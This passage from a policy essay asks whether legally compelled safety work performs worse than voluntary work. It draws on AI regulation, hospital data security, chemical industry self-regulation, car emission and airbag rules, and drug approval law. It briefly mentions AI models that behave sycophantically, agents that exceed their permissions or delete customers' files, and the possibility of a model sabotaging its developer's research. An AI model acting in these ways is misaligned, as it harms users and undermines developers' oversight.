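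We would expect roughly this pattern if the same law discouraged committed developers and disciplined reluctant ones. Regulatory fines may also do less harm to good motives than compensation paid to victims, because a fine paid to the state is hard to mistake for the price of a service. However, a student deciding whether to finish a boring task is in a very different position from a board deciding whether to delay a model, and concern for safety within a company is spread across people who may react differently.

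Research on rewards also suggests that they do not usually reduce motivation. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined experiments with 2,894 people who use natural resources. On average, payments increased conservation, and conservation did not suffer after the payments stopped. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* finds that lost motivation is often not a concern but warns that an incentive may shift effort away from other worthwhile activities. Competition between tasks would then be a more serious worry for AI law than lost motivation.

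### When companies define compliance

In the multitask model, the regulator knows what counts as measured work. In practice, a vague law leaves people to work this out, and companies usually do so first. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of this process, called legal endogeneity, from American civil rights law. The 1964 Civil Rights Act banned employment discrimination but didn't make clear how employers should comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. As these spread, people came to see them as what a responsible employer does. Company lawyers told clients that these measures protected them, and judges eventually began to treat them as evidence that no discrimination had occurred.

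*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. They did so most often when the worker had little power or when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intentions. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a structure without asking whether it worked. Some of that association may arise because judges who already favour the employer mention its grievance procedure as a convenient reason.

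The features that made judges defer are even more pronounced in AI safety, because a framework or a safety committee is much easier to see than its effect on a release. There are often no official standards that might settle whether a company's measures are adequate. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* explains that European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards on high-risk systems, so companies have been deciding for themselves what counts as an acceptable error rate or adequate human oversight. If a system later harms someone, a court may have little to compare it with except its maker's own documents.

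With frontier models, company practice became law before a court was involved. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals, such as SB 1047, failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Several states also give legal weight to voluntary AI standards, which can affect whether a court finds a company negligent or how much it has to pay, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards standards that the industry controls.

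That suspicion is reasonable, but events would have gone the same way if the companies' methods were the best available, since legislators had few other places to look. It may help that committed developers wrote the early practices, because a law based on those practices requires reluctant developers to follow better examples than their own. But a reluctant developer can easily copy a committed developer's documents without copying the judgement behind them. If courts come to accept the documents as enough, the committed developer will get no legal credit for its extra work.

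### A weak rule in the wrong place

The discussion so far involves only one company and the state. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product together. A developer makes a general-purpose model, then a specialist, such as a medical software company, adapts it and sells it. Each chooses how much to invest in safety, and they share the revenue.

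A simple version with invented numbers shows how a safety rule can make the product less safe. Suppose buyers pay 2 for each unit of safety in the finished product, the two companies split that money equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5. The product's safety is 1, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell products with a safety of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the developer can now add no safety and leave the specialist to do everything. The specialist spends 0.81 to reach the minimum and receives 0.9, so it still makes a profit of 0.09 and stays in business. The developer earns 0.9 without doing any safety work, up from 0.75. The product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

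A much weaker minimum of 0.7 would change nothing, because the developer would earn only 0.7 by leaving the work to the specialist. In the full model, which also includes product performance, Laufer and colleagues proved that some minimum will backfire whenever costs follow this squared form and the companies would have invested something in both safety and performance without regulation. A minimum can backfire only if it is at or below the level the companies would have reached on their own. It can do so when it applies to the specialist alone, or to both companies with most of the burden on the specialist, but never when it applies only to the developer.

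The result relies on several strong assumptions. It assumes that safety is a single number everyone can observe, that penalties are strict enough to make companies always comply or leave the market, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglects. It also assumes that both companies invest in safety only because buyers pay more for safer products. A developer that would have invested nothing has no investment to withdraw, and one that cared about safety for its own sake would have less reason to leave the work to its customers.

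For catastrophic risks, the assumption about the specialist is the least realistic. A medical software company can test whether an AI model gives sound medical advice, but it probably can't remove the AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon or find out whether it would sabotage its developer's research. When a developer uses an AI model internally, no specialist is involved. The theoretical model is therefore a better argument against regulating only the uses of AI than against laws such as SB 53, which place duties on the developer.

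### Equal terms and inside leverage

In the same model, well-placed rules make the product safer and both companies richer. If the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.6 and the finished product to reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84, compared with 0.75 before. Neither would have invested that much on its own, because it would have paid the whole cost of its extra work and received only half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device, because each company can invest more when it knows the other can't take advantage of it.

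Competing developers could gain from a shared rule for a similar reason, but only on work that a regulator can check. The multitask model suggests that this limit can make a willing company less safe. Suppose a company with *v* = 3 loses 1 unit of business for every unit of safety work it does, of either kind, that its rivals skip. It behaves as if *v* were 2 and does 1.33 units each of measured work (*m*) and unmeasured work (*u*), so its safety, *m* + 3*u*, is 5.33. If a law makes all its rivals do the measured work, the company no longer loses business by doing that work, which has the same effect as a reward for it. The company moves to *m* = 2.67 and *u* = 0.67, and its safety falls to 4.67.

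If the law removed the competitive loss from both kinds of work, the company would return to *m* = 2 and *u* = 2, and to a safety of 8. A regulator can't check the unmeasured work, but it may be able to make rushing less profitable. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task it can't measure by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. For example, a compulsory waiting period before release would give every developer's testers more time without letting a rival gain a lead. Willing developers could use that time for testing, though reluctant ones might waste it.

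A legal duty can also strengthen employees who already care about safety. A safety team that wants another month of testing usually has to argue with colleagues who have a launch date and a customer waiting. If the law requires the testing, executives can't refuse it without breaking the law, and the company's lawyers will probably side with the safety team. Even a company with indifferent leaders might then behave as though *v* were higher. If *v* were effectively 2, the minimum of *m* = 1.5 would come with *u* = 1.25, and safety would be 5.25, compared with 1.5 for a wholly indifferent company under the same rule.

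This leverage depends on the staff having real authority or something specific they can cite. Krieger and colleagues describe research showing that employers often gave their equal-opportunity offices no power to make changes, and that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities. Hiring and promotion goals with deadlines, for which the government would hold the employer accountable, did increase the number of women and minority managers.

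Regulators can't easily write a specific duty for a problem nobody has anticipated. The testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o had no rule about sycophancy to cite. Requiring OpenAI to answer its testers' objections in writing before release might have helped them more, because that duty would have applied whatever the fault was.

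## Where it has been measured, does compelled safety work perform worse?

Compelled safety work seems to achieve less than voluntary work in hospital data security, the field where researchers have come closest to comparing the two. But the same data suggest that hospitals had fewer security failures under legal pressure than they would have had without it. Studies of factories and other workplaces also find that rules and inspections can make firms safer. Nobody appears to have made either comparison for AI developers.

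### Hospital data security

American hospitals have to disclose breaches of patient data, so researchers can count them. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, used these records to ask whether it matters when and why a hospital buys security tools such as firewalls and encryption. They called a purchase proactive if it came before the hospital had suffered a failure and reactive if it came after. They also recorded whether a law was putting pressure on the hospital. The sample was 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Vanderbilt's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

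Hospitals with more proactive spending had fewer failures, while reactive spending made no detectable difference. Proactive spending was less effective where a law applied. Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones.

One version of their analysis estimates what each hospital's tools cost. Leaving aside reactive spending and traits such as hospital size, it makes the failure rate proportional to

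exp(−0.041*x* − 1.550*L* + 0.032*xL*),

where *x* is proactive spending and *L* is 1 if a law applied and 0 if not. Without a law, each unit of spending cuts the failure rate by about 4 per cent. With a law, it cuts the rate by only 0.9 per cent, so legal pressure goes with a loss of more than three-quarters of the benefit.

The middle term suggests that compulsion helped, even in the study that best supports calling compelled work second-rate. For a hospital with no proactive spending, the failure rate was 79 per cent lower if a law applied. Because hospitals under legal pressure got less from each purchase, this advantage shrank as spending rose and disappeared at about 48 units.

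Neither estimate is precise. The margin of error on the 79 per cent runs from roughly 23 to 94 per cent, and the weaker return under a law is only borderline statistically significant in this version. Places that pass security laws may also have had safer hospitals to begin with.

More seriously, the study counts a hospital as compelled whenever a law applied to it, even if the hospital would have bought the same firewall anyway. The compelled group therefore mixes committed hospitals with reluctant ones, and we can't tell from the data how well the reluctant ones did.

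An earlier survey shows more clearly what half-hearted compliance looks like. *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry* (Kwon and Johnson, 2012) grouped 204 hospitals by which of 17 security practices they had adopted. In the weakest group, 93 per cent had technical safeguards, close to the 99 per cent elsewhere, and 97 per cent had signed agreements with the outside companies that handled their data. But only 20 per cent had training programmes for those companies, compared with 96 per cent in the strongest group, and only 13 per cent regularly audited how they shared patient data. The weakest group had bought the equipment and signed the contracts but skipped much of the ongoing work. These hospitals were also smaller, so they may have lacked money more than interest, and all the data were self-reported.

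#### Symbolic adopters

Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to separate hospitals that took security seriously from those that adopted it for show, using data on more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Legislation required a baseline of security spending across the sector, so the differences they found are mostly among hospitals that were all under some compulsion.

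Because no record shows whether a hospital has adopted a practice sincerely, Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups according to how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. Traits such as size and ownership helped predict which group a hospital belonged to. They interpreted one group as symbolic adopters. Its members tended to be older, smaller, for-profit or faith-based, and less adventurous with information technology. Security spending reduced breaches only in the other group, and the benefit took time to appear.

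This fits the idea that symbolic compliance wastes money, but it is weak evidence about motives. A small, old hospital might get little from its security spending because it can't attract good engineers. It is also somewhat circular to sort hospitals partly by their pattern of breaches and then find that one group has a worse pattern.

### What perfect compliance leaves out

Even a hospital that sincerely followed every rule could have been insecure if the rules were bad. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) assumed perfect compliance and looked for what could still go wrong. Six researchers went line by line through three American security standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, and found 148 problems. Some rules would directly expose sensitive data, others left out a necessary step, and some were so vague that a reasonable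 reader could follow them and do the wrong thing.

Four compliance experts then checked 49 of the problems, giving priority to the more serious ones. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use such standards as literal checklists, even though the government body behind much of the underlying guidance insists that nobody should. Stevens and colleagues also note that auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the payment card standard in September 2013, two months before its massive data breach.

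The study shows that a company can comply fully with a standard and still fall short on safety. It doesn't show that compliance makes anyone less secure, because the researchers set out to find flaws and had no comparison group of organizations without standards. A committed company would presumably notice and fix some of the 148 problems, while one that did only what the standards required would leave them all in place. If so, some of the gap between compelled and voluntary work comes from the quality of the rules, and a regulator can reduce it by rewriting them. That may be slow, since Stevens and colleagues found no clear process even for reporting a flaw in a standard. Their work did lead to one change in the payment card rules.

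### The problem of who volunteers

Companies that do safety work voluntarily usually differ from the rest before they start, which makes it hard to establish that voluntary work is better. Suppose that without a new security system, careful hospitals would have 4 breaches a year per 100 hospitals and careless hospitals would have 10, and that the system halves either rate. At first only the careful hospitals buy it, and their rate falls to 2. Then a law makes the careless hospitals buy it too, and their rate falls to 5. The compelled buyers now have two and a half times the breach rate of the voluntary buyers, although the system worked equally well for both.

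A researcher who knows each hospital's earlier record can avoid that mistake by comparing changes instead of levels. But this doesn't correct for a second kind of selection. Hospitals tend to buy a system voluntarily when they expect it to help them, so a law mostly adds hospitals where the system helps less. It might halve breaches at a large hospital with thousands of online records and cut them by a tenth at a small rural one. Compelled purchases would then do less good on average, but reluctance wouldn't be the cause, because the rural hospital would have got the same small benefit if its staff had wanted the system.

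Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for self-selection. Such corrections depend on correctly modelling which hospitals choose to invest, and the model can easily omit factors that are hard to record, such as a conscientious head of security. Even an experiment that assigned legal duties at random, which is possible in principle, could not randomly assign a company's concern for safety.

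### Volunteers who did no better

In the chemical industry, selection seems to have worked in the opposite direction. The main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was poor and falling, partly because of the accident in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Companies had to join the programme or leave the association. The programme set out more than 100 management practices, but members chose their own targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the rules, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

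King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked toxic emissions at 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that they found no sign of a benefit.

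Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried harder to deal with selection. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, points out that selection could bias the result either way. Firms struggling to cut pollution may join to get help, which makes the programme look useless, while firms that were going to cut it anyway may join for the credit, which makes it look effective.

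Their solution relies on companies joining as a whole, while pollution comes from individual plants. If local regulators put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join the programme, but that pressure shouldn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. They could therefore study plants whose owners had joined for reasons that had little to do with the plant itself. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this is roughly four years of lost progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't spread to the company's others, which may not be quite true.

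The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3 per cent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent on the same baseline. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but membership reduced accidents in both estimates.

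One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mainly harm other people. If that is right, a voluntary programme works best for harms a company already wants to avoid. An AI developer has good commercial reasons to stop its agents from deleting customers' files, but much weaker ones to stop a stranger from using its model to build a weapon.

Responsible Care also had no outside checks for most of this period. The association made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a warning for Illinois, where auditors, like Responsible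 Care's certifiers, will check whether a company follows its own procedures.

These studies compare companies that signed a voluntary code with companies that didn't, and both groups had to obey the same environmental laws. They show that signing a code is a poor way to identify a committed company, because companies with bad records may have the most to gain from looking respectable. They don't show that compelled work is as good as a committed company's work.

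### Inspections and compulsory plans

The best evidence that pressure improves safety comes from workplace inspections, because regulators chose some of the workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7) and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (interval 8.3 to 51.3). There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to fail.

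The total cost of injuries seems to have fallen by a larger percentage than their number, though the intervals for the two estimates overlap. This is some evidence that inspected employers did not just report fewer injuries. Employers can hide a sprained wrist more easily than an amputation, so if they had only stopped reporting minor injuries, we would expect the cost to have fallen by less than the number. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study of a federal programme, found a similar effect. It estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent, and that choosing better which workplaces to inspect could have prevented up to twice as many.

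All these workplaces were already under the same safety rules, so the studies measure the effect of adding inspections to a law, not the effect of the law itself. They also didn't record anyone's motives. The improvement presumably came from workplaces that had been doing too little, since an inspector can do little for an employer that has already fixed everything. Some of those employers were probably reluctant, but others may just not have noticed a hazard, such as an unguarded machine, until an inspector pointed it out.

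Laws that make companies write plans are closer to what California requires of AI developers. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Lori Bennear's 2007 study covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. But the states that passed these laws may have been getting cleaner for other reasons, and the plants reported their own figures.

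The compulsory plans seem to have reduced pollution, while Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, did not. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if voluntary work were always better. In both cases, companies wrote their own plans and chose their own targets. The public could also look up how many pounds of chemicals each plant released in both cases, so publicity alone can't explain the difference. The comparison is loose because the firms and methods differ, but it suggests that compulsion doesn't automatically turn planning into paperwork.

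In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act carried out their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to carry out these promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

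The finding about threats may partly reflect selection, since regulators have more reason to threaten firms they already distrust. If the effect is causal, heavy surveillance and explicit threats have opposite effects, and a study that grouped them as "regulation" could easily find no effect. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. The strongest reason to agree is the poor record of habitual offenders, because regulators most need something that works on those companies.

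Some evidence suggests that mandates help poor performers among hospitals too. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* reports that Johnson and Kwon found that compliance with federal privacy rules and similar mandates improved data protection among the worst hospitals. They also found that hospitals that regularly updated a security plan got far more from their spending. Kroll sells security services, so it has an interest in the second finding, but the first matches the benefit that the 2014 study found where a law applied.

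### Do the generous cut back?

A legal minimum could also lower safety by giving committed companies permission to do less. India's Companies Act of 2013 provides an unusual test, although it concerns spending on social causes instead of safety. Firms above certain size or profit thresholds were supposed to spend at least 2 per cent of their average net profit on causes such as education and health. At first, a firm that fell short only had to explain why.

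In a 2018 study, Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna compared firms' spending before and after the rule. The rule increased overall spending among the firms it covered. Firms that had been spending less than 2 per cent raised their spending, but those that had been spending more reduced it.

A simple model of costs and penalties doesn't predict the reduction, since a minimum of 2 per cent gives a firm that spends 3 per cent no reason to change. Dharmapala and Khanna discuss the explanation that generous firms had partly been paying to stand out, and giving does less to distinguish a firm once every large firm has to give. Managers may also have treated the legal minimum as official guidance on how much was enough. Some of the fall may not be an effect of the law, because a firm that spends an unusually large amount in one year tends to spend less in the next anyway. Some may also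 be a change in reporting, because the Act changed what firms could count.

If generous firms were partly trying to stand out, AI laws could have the same effect on published safety frameworks. In 2024, a framework distinguished a company from competitors that hadn't written one. California now requires every large frontier developer to have one, so a developer that wants credit for being careful has to do something else. It might run deeper tests and invite outsiders to check them, or decide that the credit is no longer worth the effort.

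The Indian firms were giving money away, though, and giving less to schools doesn't make a company more likely to have a disaster. Safety work also protects the company that does it, which is probably one reason the large chemical companies that Gunningham and colleagues interviewed commonly went beyond legal requirements.

### The three comparisons

The table groups the findings by which of three comparisons they inform, but several studies fit none of them. Angst and colleagues and the 2012 survey compared hospitals under similar legal pressure, and Stevens and colleagues compared compliance with an ideal. The Responsible Care studies compared firms that had signed a voluntary code with firms that hadn't. Short and Toffel studied when firms keep voluntary promises.

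| Comparison | Evidence | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled work against voluntary work | Kwon and Johnson, hospital data | Proactive spending achieves less under a law | The study infers compulsion from the existence of a law |
| A firm under pressure against the same kind of firm without it | Levine and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues, inspections | About 9 per cent fewer injuries | Both groups were already under the same rules |
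| | Bennear, planning laws | Larger cuts in toxic releases | States chose whether to pass the laws |
| | Kwon and Johnson, hospital data | Fewer failures where a law applied, at low levels of spending | Places with such laws may differ in other ways |
| Firms that already did more than the minimum | Dharmapala and Khanna, Indian social spending | Generous firms cut back | Spending is not safety, and unusually high spending tends to fall anyway |
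| | Gunningham and colleagues, chemical companies | Large firms commonly went beyond the rules | Managers described their own conduct |

The second comparison has the strongest evidence because it includes the only randomized studies. The first depends heavily on one study of hospitals, and its results could mean that compelled work is worse mainly because laws reach firms with less to gain from it. There is little evidence on the third from safety itself. It is more likely than not that compelled work is worse than voluntary work, and considerably more likely that it is better than nothing.

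### How much of this applies to AI?

Researchers found these effects by counting large numbers of ordinary failures. Angst and colleagues' data covered about 45,000 hospital-years and included 938 breaches, or about one every 48 hospital-years. The 12 companies that published or updated AI safety frameworks in 2025 would need about 3,750 years to produce as many company-years. Nobody will be able to show by counting failures that a law has made an AI catastrophe 9 per cent less likely.

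The results probably carry over best to frequent, visible AI failures, such as agents that exceed their permissions or leak private data. An inspector who finds a developer's test environment left connected to the internet is doing much the same job as one who finds a machine without a guard. The results carry over worst to the search for dangers nobody has described yet, because none of these studies measured how well a firm looks for new kinds of hazard. That search is also where we expect a reluctant developer to do worst.

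State planning laws and Responsible Care are the closest parallels to California's SB 53, which also lets companies write their own plans. The planning laws are a reason to think that a compulsory plan can change what firms do even when the state doesn't dictate its contents. But a chemical plant's managers and the public could see from one number whether its plan was working. A frontier developer has no such number for the risk that its model will help someone build a weapon, so its framework might turn out more like Responsible Care, whose members reported steady progress while their emissions fell no faster than other firms'.

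American hospitals and workplaces were also numerous enough for researchers to compare those that faced a law or an inspection with those that didn't. Nearly all the large American frontier developers will come under the same state laws at the same time. A regulator could create a comparison by choosing at random which model releases to examine closely, then counting the faults found in both groups over the following months. With only a few dozen releases a year, it could detect a large effect on common faults but would probably miss one as small as 9 per cent.

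## When has the law made unwilling firms build safer products?

Laws have made unwilling firms build much safer products when a regulator could measure the result, someone already had a prototype of the solution, and the firms could not sell without complying. American carmakers fought exhaust limits and airbags in the same years. They accepted exhaust limits within about a decade but took roughly twice as long to accept airbags, where the government had less power over them. These cases show how much a law can improve on what firms would have done voluntarily, but they provide little evidence about whether a firm committed to safety would have done better still.

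### The Clean Air Act

By the late 1950s the inventor Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, which uses metals such as platinum to turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Carmakers did not adopt it, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the case ended in a settlement. A carmaker had little to gain from going first. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* quotes the president of the automotive engineers' society, who wrote in 1970 that buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that regulation therefore had to shape the market.

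The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 stopped tying federal exhaust limits to what existing technology could achieve. Carmakers had to cut emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by at least 90 per cent in their 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent in their 1976 models. The law's chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, accepted that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls this approach technology forcing. The regulator sets a limit and a deadline that firms can meet only with technology that has proved feasible on an experimental scale but is not yet in wide commercial use.

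Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy" (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). The law let companies apply for a one-year delay if they had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable. Five applied in the spring of 1972. The evidence covered 500 test cars, including 116 run by makers of catalysts and similar devices, whom the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had subpoenaed. Only one car had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which cars had to stay within them. The EPA still refused the delay, predicting from adjusted test results that the technology would probably be ready.

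A federal appeals court sent that decision back in February 1973, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. Writing for the court, Leventhal (1973) doubted that the government would ever shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. If one of the three big carmakers missed the deadline, he expected officials to relax the limit to a level that company could meet. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and the new controls made cars drive worse, so Ford might have spent heavily on complying and then lost customers to a rival that had done less.

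Two months later the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, granted the delay but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. He explained in his decision, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), that carmakers could learn to mass-produce converters for California before fitting them to every model.

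| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original target for 1975 (nitrogen oxides 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

No new cars sold in the United States in 1974 had catalytic converters, but more than 80 per cent did in 1975. The EPA had demanded far fewer, since Ruckelshaus thought most models could meet the national limits without them. Carmakers probably chose converters because their earlier method of cutting emissions, adjusting the engine, hurt performance and fuel economy, while a converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine. Once carmakers knew how to make them, converters were the cheapest way to comply and also made for better cars.

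Congress eventually put off the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and weakened the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams. Even so, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, found that new American vehicles' emissions per mile have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1967, and that exhaust standards caused most of the fall. They also found that the standards were not cost-effective, partly because limits on new cars do not lead owners to scrap old ones, which produce most of the pollution.

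The EPA could measure exhaust in a laboratory, and carmakers needed a certificate from the agency before selling a model. The agency could also order recalls if cars failed later. Lead in petrol ruins catalysts, a problem carmakers couldn't solve on their own, so the EPA made oil companies supply unleaded fuel.

The industry's reluctance still affected the outcome. Congress had hoped for new kinds of engine, but carmakers had billions invested in the old kind and worked mostly on catalytic converters. Two Japanese companies, Honda and the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell different engines that could achieve lower emissions without one. They may have cared more about smog or just seen an opening in the American market.

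### Airbags

In 1970 federal safety officials ordered carmakers to fit "passive" protection, which works without the occupant doing anything, to front seats by July 1973 and to all seats a year later. As with exhaust, the test was concrete. Officials would crash a car head-on at up to 30 miles an hour and measure the effect on a dummy.

Airbags also offered a likely solution. General Motors fitted them to 1,000 Chevrolets in 1973 and ordered 100,000 sensor systems. But it sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags over the next three years and then gave up. Ford preferred a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), accepted it as an alternative.

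A new version of the rule in 1977 gave carmakers until the early 1980s to comply. They planned to fit about 99 per cent of cars with automatic seat belts, most of which an owner could easily detach for good. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, arguing that such belts might save few lives. State Farm, an insurer that had to pay when its customers got hurt, went to court. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it should at least have considered requiring airbags if detachable belts were the problem. The Court described the industry's campaign against airbags as the "regulatory equivalent of war", but its ruling did not require them. A 1984 rule still allowed automatic belts, and Congress did not pass a law requiring airbags until 1991.

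Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that airbags took so much longer than converters because of politics and the regulatory process, not because they were costlier or more complex. In earlier work they pointed out that Congress had written the exhaust deadlines into the statute, so a long postponement required another Act, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own airbag rule and the carmakers knew it. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects the technical difficulties that carmakers and their suppliers had to solve together. Those difficulties may explain some of the delay, but they don't easily explain why General Motors stopped selling airbags after it had already put them into production.

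Carmakers brought airbags back in the late 1980s, and one history of the dispute attributes this mainly to customers who had become willing to pay for safety. The 1984 rule was taking effect at the same time, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of customer demand.

That uncertainty affects the government's estimate of lives saved. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, a report for NHTSA, estimated that safety technologies covered by federal standards saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. It attributed 552,174 of these, or 64 per cent, to the standards and the rest to equipment that carmakers had adopted voluntarily. (NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.)

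Simons and colleagues made the split by looking at what share of new cars had each technology in the last model year before the government proposed requiring it. If 30 per cent had it then and 100 per cent had it later, they credited the law with the other 70 per cent. This assumes that voluntary adoption would have stayed at 30 per cent, which probably gives the law too much credit. They may also have given it too little, because they counted early voluntary equipment as fully effective even though some of it may not have met the final standard. Even if the true figure were half their estimate, the standards would have saved about 276,000 lives.

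### Proof that medicines work

The United States first required evidence that new drugs were safe in 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people. A company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened, and it did not generally have to show that the drug worked.

The sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around the world, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it in the United States because the evidence was too thin. The law that followed in 1962 barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. It also required them to supply well-controlled studies by qualified experts showing that the drug worked.

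The law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Thirty panels of outside experts reviewed about 3,400 formulations between 1966 and 1969. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the panels found only 12 per cent effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then collected more evidence and fought many of the companies in hearings and court. By 1984 it had nearly finished and had judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

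The review is an unusually good record of what an industry sold when nobody made it prove that its products worked. Many of the companies probably believed in their drugs, as did the doctors who prescribed them, because patients often recover anyway. The law stopped companies from selling drugs that failed their trials, whether they believed in the drugs or didn't care if they worked. It also had drawbacks, and for two decades people argued over whether the FDA was keeping useful medicines from patients for too long.

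The FDA had to know whether patients who took a drug did better than similar patients who didn't, but not how to invent the drug or even why it worked. The company's motives still affected how honestly it ran the trials, but they mattered much less to the FDA's decision.

Control over sales did not prevent wide experimental use of unapproved drugs. While Kelsey was holding up the application, the American licensee gave thalidomide to nearly 20,000 patients, some of them pregnant, without the FDA's knowledge. The agency later identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug. The 1962 law therefore had the FDA watch experimental use more closely and generally required participants' consent.

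### Why these laws worked

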